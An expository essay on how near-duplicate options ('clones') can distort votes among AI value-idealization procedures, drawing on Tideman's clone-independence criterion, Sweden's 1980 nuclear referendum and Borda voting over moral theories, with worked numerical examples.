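# Near-duplicate options in a vote on value-idealization procedures, and the voting rules that resist them

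## Idealization procedures, menus and the idea of a clone

A value-idealization procedure is a specified method for deriving what people would value if they had better information and had reflected for longer. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where some writers hold that what is good for a person depends on what an improved version of that person would want. AI researchers took it up because nobody can write down everything humans care about. An engineer might instead describe a process for finding it out, and build an AI system that acts on the result.

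There are many such processes, and they may well give different results. If the public votes on which one to use, whoever writes the ballot decides which procedures go on the menu (the list of options printed on the ballot) and in how many versions. Under some voting rules, adding a second version of one procedure, with only a minor setting changed, can make a quite different procedure win, even though no voter has changed their mind. Voting theorists call options that voters treat as near-identical "clones", and they call the property that protects an election from them "independence of clones".

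### Extrapolating what people want

The best-known idealization procedure is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. He decides to take A, but he wants the diamond and would have asked for B if he had known where it was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting "volition", and calls any method that computes it from knowledge of Fred's mind a "dynamic". An idealization procedure is a dynamic in that sense.

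Fred lacks only one fact, but Yudkowsky wants to correct much more for humanity as a whole. His extrapolated people know more and think faster than present people, and they have become more like the people they wished they were. They have also grown up "farther together", so the procedure has to model how people would influence one another, not just what each would become alone.

Yudkowsky would then combine people's wishes by weighing how strong and settled they are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, settled one held by 10%. Where people's future wishes are too unpredictable, the system should leave the options open and wait. He was unsure about much of this. Partway through the essay, he decided that his rules about how much agreement the system needs before it acts probably did not belong in the starting design,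 but he left both the rules and his change of mind in the published text.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind exactly. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for setting an AI system's goal by specifying a process that yields it. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his version was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

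*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, outlines it. One makes a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI system's goal is then whatever utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) the brain comes up with. The post compares this with defining *n* as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is perfectly clear even though *n* is very hard to compute.

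So the two proposals differ on a large question, whether to extrapolate one person or everybody, and a menu with both would offer a real choice. The trouble comes from the small questions within each proposal.

### Settings that a drafter can vary

When asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described an imaginary set of upgrades: insert new knowledge into a person's mind, have them think for a year, then see what opinions they hold after growing up for fifty years. The fifty years was an illustration, and his argument doesn't depend on choosing fifty rather than forty or a hundred. But anyone who runs such a procedure has to choose a number, and each number gives a different version of the procedure.

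*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises this point against Christiano's proposal. It argues that the proposal replaces the question of right and wrong, which people have debated for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which hardly anyone has a trustworthy intuition. The post acknowledges that the simulated brain's moral views might settle after long enough, in which case the exact length would matter little. But whether they settle could depend on the other settings.

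One of those is the information supplied. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, distinguishes better information from more time to consider moral arguments and from better self-knowledge. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, believing they act out of goodness, might stop after seeing a printout of their own emotions that shows a lot of bitterness. A procedure could supply only facts about the outside world, or add the arguments, or add the printout as well. It could also supply the same material in a different order, and a person who reads two persuasive books in one order may reach different conclusions than if they had read them in the other.

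The modelling choices extend to bodily states. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. One reason to leave hunger out of the model is that hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable. But the capacity to be hungry is also part of what grounds sympathy with others, which favours including it. A third version, as a compromise, would model hunger but let the brain make no decisions while hungry.

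Procedures also differ in the order of their steps. A procedure can extrapolate each person separately and then combine the results, or it can bring people together first and extrapolate the group. The steps within a single person's extrapolation can also be ordered in different ways. Yudkowsky would have the procedure determine whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before determining what Fred's extrapolated volition wants from an AI system. If the first attempt to find agreement failed, he was also willing to let the procedure try one alternative order of evaluation before giving up.

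Ten lengths of reflection, four packages of information and two orders of operation make 80 versions of what most people would recognize as one procedure. A drafter can add all of them to the menu just by writing them down, whereas every extra candidate in an election for office is a person who has to agree to stand.

Yudkowsky saw a related danger in programmers trying one acceptable procedure after another to find one that suited them especially well, which he would call gerrymandering. He would allow them three tries, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), but he thought they should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen, or four bits. These programmers gain influence by choosing among the versions themselves, whereas a drafter who pads a menu leaves the choice to the voters and needs only a fair guess at how they will rank the options.

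No one can settle the small questions by running the candidate procedures and checking which gives the right answer. If a person's true values just are whatever a good procedure yields, there is no separate answer to check against. That is one reason a vote might look attractive.

The vote is hypothetical, however. In Yudkowsky's plan, the programmers choose the first procedure. He hoped it would work well enough to identify the procedure people would prefer and then replace itself with that one, but he conceded that different starting points might lead to different final answers. His plan includes direct voting only later, once people's decisions match their volitions. Elections with duplicated options, by contrast, are ordinary events, and their theory is well developed.

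### A class treasurer and a definition

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with an election for class treasurer in which Tideman, then 12, was running against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Tideman won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

The class used plurality, under which each voter names one option and the option named most often wins. Tideman, looking back, supposes that Charlotte's voters all ranked Michelle second and Michelle's voters all ranked Charlotte second. Without Charlotte on the ballot, Michelle would then have won by 23 votes to 13. Tideman, himself a candidate, did not need to persuade any classmate because he could influence what was on the ballot, as the drafter of a menu can.

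One could stop the trick by allowing only one option of each kind, roughly as political parties do when they settle on a single candidate before the public votes. Tideman objected that the full electorate then loses the chance to choose among similar candidates. The same objection applies to idealization procedures. If the menu can hold only one version of each, the drafter alone decides whether the simulated reflection lasts fifty years or a hundred. Tideman preferred to look for voting rules that leave similar options on the ballot and make the trick useless.

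This required a definition of "similar", which he based on the ballots. A clone set is a group of two or more options, smaller than the whole menu, such that no voter ranks an outside option between two members of the group or level with any of them. The members therefore form an unbroken block on every ballot, though their order within it may differ from voter to voter. The size limits exclude only trivial cases, since a single option and the complete menu always form blocks.

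Tideman justifies the definition by noting that such rankings are consistent with voters locating all the options in some shared perceptual space, with the members of the clone set arbitrarily close together. These rankings do not prove that voters see the options as near-identical.

A voting rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever a clone set is on the ballot:

1. A member of the clone set wins if and only if some member of the set still wins after one of the members leaves the ballot.
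2. An option outside the clone set wins if and only if that same option still wins after any one of the clones leaves the ballot.

Plurality fails both conditions in the treasurer election. Michelle and Charlotte form a clone set if Tideman's assumption about second choices is right. Neither girl wins when both stand, but Michelle wins if Charlotte is removed, which breaks the first condition. Tideman, the option outside the clone set, wins with Charlotte on the ballot and loses without her, which breaks the second.

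Neither condition determines which member of a winning clone set should win. A rule could be independent of clones and still pick the member that most voters like less. Composition consistency, a stronger requirement, also covers this choice.

### Rankings, not wording

The definition does not refer to the content of the options. This is easy to forget when the options are documents, because people tend to compare documents line by line.

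Yudkowsky discusses a safeguard called a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and can veto it before the AI system goes irrevocably into action. Two ten-page procedures could be identical except for one sentence, which appoints a Last Judge in the first and rules one out in the second. A voter who is frightened of an unstoppable machine might rank the first at the top of the ballot and the second at the bottom, with every other option in between, in which case the two are not clones. Conversely, two procedures with very different designs are clones if voters rank them next to each other on every ballot, perhaps because all the voters care about some feature that the two share.

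An official who reads the menu before the vote therefore cannot tell for certain which options are clones. The official can identify them afterwards if voters rank the options, but usually not if voters can mark only one, as Tideman notes of plurality. The definition is also strict, since one voter in a million who ranks an outside option between two clones is enough to disqualify them. Real duplicates are therefore mostly approximate clones, which most but not all voters rank side by side.

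Voters don't have to be indifferent between clones. Tideman reserves the term "perfect clones" for options that every voter would rank as tied, and he uses approval voting, in which voters mark as many options as they approve of, to show why the difference matters. Perfect clones do no damage under that rule (ties aside), because anyone who approves of one will approve of them all, but ordinary clones can. If each child in Tideman's class had approved of only their first choice, the count would again have been 13, 12 and 11, and Michelle would still have lost because her friend was on the ballot.

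### Three ways for a clone to change the result

Michelle's case is an example of vote-splitting, in which an option loses votes because similar options divide its support. Under plurality, a new clone takes first places only from the other members of its own set, so only that set can be hurt. A drafter who wants a procedure to lose under plurality can therefore add more versions of it to the ballot.

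The opposite effect is teaming, the gain an option makes when similar options are added beside it. Tideman finds it in the Borda count, under which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it and the highest total wins. Suppose a clone of option *x* is added and every voter ranks it immediately below *x*. Every ballot then gives *x* an extra point, while a rival gets one only from voters who ranked it above *x*, so *x* gains on any rival that it beats on at least one ballot. A drafter who favors *x* can therefore help it by adding more versions of it, preferably slightly worse ones.

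Crowding is less familiar. A clone of one losing option changes which other option wins, and the duplicated option neither wins before nor wins after. Copeland's method, which scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its head-to-head losses, can produce it with four voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 1 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

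X beats Y by three votes to one, Z beats X by three to one, and Y and Z tie. The scores are 1 for Z, 0 for X and −1 for Y, so Z wins. If two clones of Y are added, X beats all three versions of Y and still loses to Z, so its score rises to 2. Z beats X and ties with every version of Y, so its score stays at 1. X now wins, because no version of Y can score more than 1 when each loses to X and can beat only the other two versions.

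This does not violate Tideman's first condition, because no version of Y wins with either menu. It violates the second, because adding versions of Y changes the winner from Z to X. Crowding is also hard to spot on the printed menu, because a drafter who wanted X would have multiplied Y, a hopeless option that seems unrelated to the contest between X and Z.

### One hundred voters

An invented electorate of 100 makes it possible to try different voting rules on the same ballots. The menu has three idealization procedures:

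- A extrapolates each person separately and then combines the results.
- B simulates a long deliberation among everyone.
- C corrects only the factual errors in people's present preferences.

C does for everybody roughly what telling Fred about the diamond would do for him. B, unlike A, includes the part of Yudkowsky's proposal in which people grow up together. The voters rank the three as follows.

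| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | A | C |
| 20 | C | A | B |

In head-to-head comparisons, A beats B by 65 to 35, because the 20 voters who like C best prefer A to B. A and B each beat C by 80 to 20. The pairwise margin is the number of voters who prefer one option to another minus the number who prefer the reverse, so it is 30 for A over B and 60 for A over C. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, and A is one with this menu.

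The drafter now replaces A with two versions. A1 gives each person 50 years of simulated reflection, and A2 gives 100. Of the 45 voters who put A first, 23 prefer A1 and 22 prefer A2. The 35 who put B first rank A1 above A2, and the 20 who put C first rank A2 above A1.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 22 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 35 | B | A1 | A2 | C |
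| 20 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

A1 and A2 are next to each other on all 100 ballots, so they form a clone set. Each beats B by 65 to 35 and C by 80 to 20, as A did. The only new pairwise comparison is between the two versions. A1 wins it by 58 to 42, which makes A1 the Condorcet winner of the longer menu. A's 45 first places are now split, with 23 for A1 and 22 for A2, while B still has 35.

These ballots contain another clone set, which the drafter did not create. On the three-option menu, every voter ranks C either first or last, so C never comes between A and B. A and B are therefore clones by Tideman's definition, although one of them keeps people apart and the other brings them together. On the four-option menu, A1, A2 and B form a clone set in the same way. With only A and C on the ballot, any rule that follows the majority picks A, by 80 to 20. If the rule is also independent of clones,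 putting B back or splitting A in two cannot make C win.

Under a rule that is independent of clones, splitting A into A1 and A2 does not affect the contest between A and B. If A wins with three options, then A1 or A2 wins with four, and if B wins with three, then B still wins with four.

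## Sweden's 1980 nuclear referendum: two similar options on a one-mark ballot

Governments use plurality for referendums as well as elections, even though it is not independent of clones, as the treasurer election showed. In Sweden's referendum on the future of nuclear power, held on 23 March 1980, voters could mark one of three options, called lines. Line 2 repeated the text of Line 1 and added more on the back of the voting slip.

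### How three lines came to be on the ballot

In the early 1970s, every party in the Swedish parliament supported a plan to build eleven reactors. The Center Party withdrew its support in 1973. By 1975 it opposed expansion, as did the Communists and the Christian Democrats, while the Social Democrats, the Liberals and the Conservatives were in favor. This put the Social Democrats on the same side as the Conservatives, normally their opponents. Holmberg and Hedberg (2013), in *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*, call this lineup very unusual, because most issues in Sweden divide the parties from left to right.

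In a 1978/79 motion to the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, the Communists asked for a referendum on whether the country should have nuclear power. The pro-nuclear parties resisted until the spring of 1979, when a reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States changed the political mood. The Social Democrats were the first to drop their opposition. In their own Riksdag motion, the Conservatives complained of a sudden about-turn, but they took part in the talks, and the parties agreed to hold the vote by mid-1980.

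That autumn, the Center Party, the Liberals and the Conservatives formed a coalition government, although they disagreed about reactors. Fälldin (1979), in *Regeringsförklaringen 12 oktober 1979*, his opening statement as prime minister, announced that a minister who belonged to no party would handle energy until after the referendum.

Parliament then fixed the date and the three options in a special law in January 1980, according to Statistics Sweden's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), the official report of the count. Holmberg and Hedberg describe the choice of three options as a tactical decision by the Social Democrats and the Conservatives. The two parties did not want to share an option, and both saw an advantage in having two "pro-nuclear" options against one "anti-nuclear" option. The Center Party and the Communists voted against the plan in parliament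 and lost to the Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives. The majority that set the options therefore consisted of the parties that backed Lines 1 and 2.

### What was on the voting slips

Under Line 1, Sweden would phase out nuclear power at whatever pace its need for electricity, jobs and prosperity allowed. Meanwhile, it would use at most twelve reactors, including those under construction. Six were running at the time, so the country could double the number before closing any. Kälvermark (1980) noted in *Swedish Public Discussion on Nuclear Power*, a month before the vote, that the front of Line 2's slip carried the same text.

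The back of Line 2's slip had a list of further measures:

- The state and the municipalities would own the nuclear plants and any other important new power stations.
- Taxes would take the excess profits from hydropower.
- Builders would no longer put direct electric heating in new permanent housing.
- Each reactor would have its own safety study, and each plant a safety committee with local members.
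- Public bodies would lead a faster program of research into renewable energy.

A Conservative could agree with every word on the front and still dislike Line 2 because of public ownership. The campaign organization Linje 2 (1980) drew the contrast differently. It claimed in its leaflet that only Line 2's backers had shown how a phase-out could work, and it proposed using nuclear power for another 20 to 25 years.

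Under Line 3, Sweden would close the six running reactors within ten years and never start the others. It would also ban uranium mining and stop exporting reactors. Voters who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently had no option that matched their view.

### The result and the sums people did with it

Turnout was 75.6 percent. Statistics Sweden gives these totals, in which blank slips count as valid votes:

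| Option | Backers in parliament | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Conservatives | 904,968 | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | 1,869,344 | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Center Party, Communists | 1,846,911 | 38.7% |
| Blank | – | 157,103 | 3.3% |

Under plurality, Line 2 beat Line 3 by 22,433 votes out of nearly 4.8 million. The parties that wanted a quick phase-out had united behind Line 3, while the other side split its votes between Lines 1 and 2. If one in 83 of Line 2's voters had marked Line 1 instead, Line 3 would have come first.

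Line 3 came first in 14 of Sweden's 24 counties, but Lines 1 and 2 together had more votes than Line 3 in all of those counties except the island of Gotland. In Stockholm county, for example, Line 3 had 38.8 percent, against 32.7 for Line 2 and 25.4 for Line 1.

Observers mostly ignored the order of the lines and added the votes for the first two together. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* reported that 58 percent had "voted yes". The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum written within two weeks of the vote, put the result at 58 percent in favor of expansion and 39 against. Decades later, Holmberg and Hedberg also combined the first two lines.

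Adding the votes for the two similar options is reasonable on the question of whether to finish the twelve reactors, because the front pages of both slips allowed finishing them. But all three lines included a phase-out, so one could also add all three and say that 96.7 percent had voted to end nuclear power. Parliament acted on both readings. Sweden started five more reactors between 1981 and 1985, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing every reactor. Only the Conservatives did not accept that date. Parliament abandoned the phase-out in 2010.

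The ballot slips for Lines 2 and 3 both promised more energy saving and renewables, so someone interested mainly in those could have added the two lines' votes and found 77.8 percent in favor. Adding similar options together after a vote repairs vote-splitting, but somebody has to decide which options count as similar. That is tolerable when politicians will interpret an advisory vote anyway. If an AI system is to act on the winning procedure, the person counting the votes would be able to choose the winner by deciding which options to combine.

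### Were Lines 1 and 2 clones?

Whether Lines 1 and 2 were clones depends on how voters ranked them, not on their identical front pages. Anyone who ranked Line 3 first must have ranked the other two next to each other. Some people who voted for Line 1 or Line 2 might have ranked Line 3 second, which would separate the two, but the slips didn't record second choices.

Researchers did question a sample of voters three times, twice before the referendum and once after it, as Researchdata.se's *Referendum study 1980* explains. Holmberg and Hedberg break the answers down by party, but the breakdown covers only the line each person voted for:

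| Party sympathy | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 67% | 13% | 17% | 3% |
| Liberals | 21% | 45% | 28% | 6% |
| Social Democrats | 5% | 74% | 19% | 2% |
| Center Party | 4% | 4% | 90% | 2% |
| Communists | 2% | 6% | 90% | 2% |

Social Democrats who did not vote for their party's line were almost four times as likely to choose Line 3 as Line 1, even though Line 1's slip had the same front page as their own party's. Conservatives who did not vote for their party's line also chose Line 3 slightly more often than Line 2. This is weak evidence about second choices, because people who rejected a pro-nuclear party's line may well have done so because they opposed nuclear power, and those who stayed loyal could have ranked the lines differently.

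Just after the campaign, 86 percent of voters could match the Conservatives with Line 1, and the same share could match the Social Democrats with Line 2. About three quarters of voters chose a line that their own party supported. For a loyal Social Democrat, which party backed each line may have mattered more than the wording.

Some Line 2 voters were not keen on nuclear power. Opposition rose again after the referendum, and Holmberg and Hedberg find that most of those who turned against nuclear power were Social Democrats who had opposed it in 1979 and then voted for Line 2. If even one of them preferred Line 3 to Line 1, Lines 1 and 2 were not clones in the strict sense. Their texts were similar, but the surviving figures cannot show that the lines were clones or even how close they came.

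Voters of this kind also help explain the drafters' tactics. On a one-mark ballot, a second slow phase-out option mainly takes votes from the first, which helps Line 3. This counts against the claim by Folkkampanjen, an anti-nuclear campaign, that the Social Democrats added Line 2 "to split the vote" because the public clearly favored a quick stop. The surveys also don't show a clear public lead for the anti-nuclear side. Opponents of nuclear power led 43 percent to 38 at the September 1979 election, but supporters had overtaken them by the referendum.

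A second option makes more sense if it appeals to people who would not vote for the first. If Line 1 had stood alone against Line 3, and everyone who chose a line had still voted, Line 1 would have needed 75 percent of Line 2's voters to win. Many of them might have switched, but they would have had to vote for the Conservatives' option. With two lines, the Social Democrats could keep their doubters, and the pro-nuclear side could claim both totals afterwards, as long as people added them together.

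### Plurality with the hundred voters

The rankings of the 100 invented voters are known, so A1 and A2 are certainly clones. As a single option, A wins under plurality with 45 votes, against 35 for B and 20 for C. When the drafter splits A, A1 gets 23 votes and A2 gets 22, so B wins with the same 35 votes, although most voters still prefer either version of A to B.

The split does not have to be so even. B wins as long as neither version of A reaches 35 votes, so the drafter needs a difference that draws at least 11 of A's 45 supporters away from the more popular version. Varying a setting that nobody cares about might not be enough if all 45 mark the version listed first. Sweden's two pro-nuclear lines divided their votes about one to two, and the larger one still narrowly came first.

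A drafter who wants C to win can split both rivals. If A becomes three versions with 15 votes each, and B becomes two with 18 and 17, C comes first with 20.

| Menu | First places | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45, 35, 20 | A |
| A1, A2, B, C | 23, 22, 35, 20 | B |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, C | 15, 15, 15, 18, 17, 20 | C |

Eighty voters rank C last on each of these menus. Any of the three procedures can therefore win under plurality with the same electorate, depending on how many versions of each the drafter lists.

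A drafter can defeat an option by splitting it, or help an option by merging its versions. If other people have proposed A1 and A2 separately, a drafter who favors A can merge them into one entry that leaves the length of reflection open. A then has 45 votes again and beats B.

Merging two similar options is sometimes harmless, but it takes the choice between them away from the voters. It can also fail if supporters of one version will not vote for the merged one. The Swedish parties avoided that risk by refusing a joint line.

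A's supporters could defend themselves by agreeing in advance to all vote for A1. Tideman's classmates, choosing between two friends for treasurer, might have managed that. Millions of voters would find this harder and would need a reliable poll to know which version to unite behind. The 22 people who prefer A2 would also have to give up their first choice before the count.

### Adding a second round

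A common remedy is the two-round runoff. If no option wins a majority in the first round, voters choose between the top two in a second.

This protects A from the split. B and A1 reach the second round with 35 and 23 votes. A1 then gains the 22 supporters of A2 and the 20 supporters of C, and beats B by 65 to 35. An uneven split would not eliminate A either, because at least one version would get 23 or more of A's 45 votes, enough to finish ahead of C.

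The protection disappears when three versions of A are on the ballot. Suppose each version is the first choice of 15 voters, and every voter ranks the three next to one another. B and C advance to the second round with 35 and 20 votes, eliminating every version of A. A's supporters prefer B to C, so B wins by 80 to 20. Any version of A would have beaten B by 65 to 35 in a direct vote.

So the two-round runoff is not independent of clones, although it prevents some of the damage. C can no longer win on any of these menus, because it would lose the second round to any version of A or B by 80 to 20. But a drafter who favors B can still make B win by adding just one more version of A than plurality would require. Instant-runoff voting removes options one at a time, so it does not eliminate all the versions of A at once.

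A second round would have put Line 2 against Line 3. If everyone who chose a line had voted again, and Lines 2 and 3 had kept their supporters, Line 3 would have needed about 51 percent of Line 1's voters to win. That seems unlikely, since two thirds of Conservatives had voted for Line 1, and Line 2 allowed the same twelve reactors as Line 1. A majority therefore probably preferred Line 2 to Line 3, but the count did not include second choices.

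### Approval and score ballots

Approval voting deals with the problem more directly, because nobody has to choose between A1 and A2. Tideman considers this one of its notable virtues. If all 45 supporters of A approve both versions, and everyone else approves only their first choice, A1 and A2 get 45 approvals each, B gets 35 and C gets 20, so some version of A wins.

If A's supporters each approve only their favorite version, the totals are 23, 22, 35 and 20, and B wins, just as it does under plurality. The voters still rank the options in the same order, but they have changed how far down their rankings they are willing to approve.

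A's supporters have a reason to approve only one version. When all of them approve both, A1 and A2 are tied, so someone who prefers 50 years can help A1 win by withdrawing approval from A2, and someone who prefers 100 years can help A2 in the same way. If 11 people in each group do this, both versions fall to 34 approvals and B wins, even though all 22 of them like B less than either version of A.

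Tideman's case for approval voting therefore assumes perfect clones, between which no voter has a preference. Even then, he noticed a problem with ties. If perfect clones A1 and A2 tie with B, a random draw that gives each option the same chance picks a version of A two times in three, compared with one time in two if A had only one version. A drafter could improve A's odds by adding more versions.

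Tideman breaks ties by putting the voters in random order. The first voter who approves of some of the tied options but not all of them strikes out the others. The next voter who distinguishes between the remaining options does the same, and so on. If several options are left at the end of the list, no voter has distinguished between them, and a random draw can pick the winner. Perfect clones are kept or struck out together, so extra copies bring no advantage.

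This procedure only breaks ties, so it cannot help with ordinary clones such as A1 and A2, whose supporters care which version wins. To split A under approval voting, a drafter has to find a setting that A's supporters care about enough to withhold approval over it.

On a score ballot, voters give each option a number, say from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. Approval voting is the simplest case, with only 0 and 1 available. If every voter gives a new version the same score as the original and leaves all other scores alone, the two tie and every other option keeps its total, so perfect clones are again harmless apart from ties.

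The extra numbers let voters express a mild preference without withholding all support. Suppose all 100 voters give their favorite option 10 points, A's supporters give the other version of A some lower score, and every other score is 0. B then has 350 points. If A's supporters give their second version 6 points, A1 gets 230 points from its own supporters and 132 from A2's, and wins with 362. If they give it 5, A1 gets 340 and B wins.

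Voters who exaggerate the difference between two versions can therefore still split their own side's support under score voting. This split results from the scores they choose to give, whereas under the Borda count, adding a version changes the points even if no voter changes their opinion of the existing options.

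## Voting among moral theories: how the Borda count rewards duplicates

The Borda count has defenders in moral philosophy. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed using it to choose between actions when a person has to act without knowing which moral theory is true. He treats each theory as a voter and each available action as a candidate. A theory's ballot counts in proportion to the person's credence in it, meaning their degree of confidence, from 0 to 100 percent, that it is true.

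MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use voting only where averaging is impossible. If every theory gave each action a number, and the numbers were comparable across theories, they would choose the action with the highest credence-weighted average. But some theories only rank actions, which is all a ranked ballot requires. On the book's reading, Kant's ethics holds that murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of those two gaps is larger.

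One of their examples is a judge called Julia, who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a later court will acquit him, and a riot then is much less likely. She divides her credence among three theories:

| Credence | Theory | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | A form of utilitarianism | Convict, retrial, acquit |
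| 34% | A form of common-sense morality | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| 31% | A theory based on duties | Acquit, retrial, convict |

If Julia followed the theory she found most likely, she would convict an innocent man. To score an option, the Borda count multiplies her percentage credence in each theory by the number of options that theory ranks below it, then adds the results. This gives 134 points to a retrial, 96 to acquittal and 70 to conviction. A retrial wins because every theory ranks it first or second.

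### The case against pairwise majorities

A retrial also beats both alternatives head-to-head, so Julia's case doesn't distinguish the Borda count from rules that always elect the Condorcet winner. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call those rules the gold standard of voting theory, but reject them for voting among moral theories because the rules violate a condition they name Updating Consistency. It requires that if someone becomes more confident in a theory, the result should not get worse according to that theory.

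Under maximin, raising one's credence in a theory can lead to an option that the theory ranks lower. Maximin, also called the Simpson–Kramer method, picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Suppose Jane, a military commander, has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, go in moderately armed, or go in heavily armed. Given her credences in five moral theories, maximin selects going in heavily armed. New arguments then lead her to raise her credence in the strictest theory from 1/16 to 5/20. Maximin now selects bombing the factory, which the strictest theory ranks below going in heavily armed. Under the Borda count, the same change in credence shifts the choice from bombing the hospital, which the strictest theory ranks last, to going in heavily armed, which it ranks second.

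The economist Hervé Moulin proved that every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can produce an election in which adding a voter with exactly the same ranking as an existing one makes the result worse for both of them. Rules that award points by position avoid this problem. Among those, only the Borda count also declares a complete tie whenever the voters divide evenly on every pair of options. The book dismisses instant-runoff voting because extra support can make an option lose.

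Critics of the Borda count often complain that voters can gain by misreporting their rankings. MacAskill and his co-authors can set this objection aside, because a moral theory cannot misreport its ranking. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines Borda voting as a way to decide which of a society's many values AI systems should follow, but misreporting matters again when people cast the ballots.

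### Two ways to flick a switch

Even with honest voters, the result depends on how someone divides up the options. The philosopher Graham Oddie pressed this objection and supplied an example, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss. Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing, flick a switch that sends the train toward one person instead, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. Her credences are:

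- 40% in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last.
- 30% in a simple Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two as equally bad.
- 30% in a sophisticated Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first, flicking second and pushing last.

To handle ties, the book scores an option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Without ties, this gives the same winner as counting only the options below. Flicking the switch gets 50 points, doing nothing gets 40 and pushing gets −90.

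Now suppose Sophie can flick the switch left or right, and every theory ranks the two as equal. Each way of flicking still has 50 points, but doing nothing rises to 60 and wins. The authors agree that this seems bizarre.

Doing nothing gains the extra points because it is now compared with flicking twice. It ranks above flicking on theories that hold 60 percent of Sophie's credence and below it on the rest. Adding a second way of flicking repeats that comparison and gives doing nothing another 20 points, while the two ways of flicking gain nothing from each other because they tie. So a perfect clone can hurt the option it duplicates if a close rival already beats that option head-to-head.

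### How a slightly worse copy adds points

Copies that voters consistently rank lower have the opposite effect. This is teaming, which Tideman found in the Borda count, and the 100 invented voters show how it works. An option's Borda score is the sum of its head-to-head tallies, here counting only the options ranked below:

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
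| A | – | 65 | 80 | 145 |
| B | 35 | – | 80 | 115 |
| C | 20 | 20 | – | 40 |

Procedure B simulates a long deliberation among everyone. A drafter who favors B adds B′, which is the same except that the computer loses one random hour of the deliberation. All 100 voters see the loss as a defect, but such a minor one that they rank B′ immediately below B.

B′ repeats every contest that B takes part in, so A gains another 65 points from its contest with B′, and C gains another 20. But B′ also creates a new contest with B, which B wins by 100 to 0. This lifts B from 115 to 215, while A rises only from 145 to 210. B now wins, although 65 of the 100 voters still prefer A to B.

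With *k* such copies, A has 145 + 65*k* points and B has 115 + 100*k*. B overtakes A at the first copy and gains another 35 points on A with each further copy.

The drafter does need to give the copies a real defect. If voters split evenly on how to rank the versions of B, each version gains only 50 points per added copy while A gains 65, so A's lead grows. For B to win outright with a single copy, at least 96 of the 100 voters must prefer the original to the copy. If 80 voters rank each copy below the original, the drafter needs three copies. If only 65 do, no number of copies is enough.

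A disputed setting is ideal for splitting a rival's votes under plurality, but it works poorly under the Borda count. When A was divided into 50-year and 100-year versions, B won under plurality. On the same ballots, the Borda count puts A1 first with 203 points, followed by A2 with 187, B with 150 and C with 60.

### Weighting the options by size

MacAskill's answer to Sophie's problem is to give each option a size. He explains it in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* (2014), and credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Drinking tea tomorrow covers more of what could happen than drinking tea tomorrow at 3pm with the left hand, so it should count as a larger option. Such an assignment of sizes is called a measure.

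An option's score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. When someone splits an option, the parts share its original size. If flicking left and flicking right each count for half, doing nothing drops back to 40 points, both ways of flicking stay at 50, and flicking the switch wins again. Some methods for training AI reward models similarly give less weight to answers that resemble others.

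The repair is exact in Sophie's case because every theory ranks the two ways of flicking as equal. The 100 invented voters, a test not in the book, are a harder case because they rank B above B′. Let A, B and C each have size 1. The book makes the sizes add up to 1, which changes the scale but not the winner. Before any copying, A scores 90, B scores 30 and C scores −120.

If B and B′ have size one half each, A stays at 90, because together they count as much as B did alone. B gains half a point on each of the 100 ballots, because B′ is ranked below it, and so rises from 30 to 80. A still wins by 90 to 80. If there are instead three versions of size one third, ranked in the same order by everyone, the top version gains two thirds of a point on each ballot and beats A by 96.7 to 90.

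| Versions of B | Size of each | A's score | Best version's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 30 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 90 | 96.7 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 90 | 120 |

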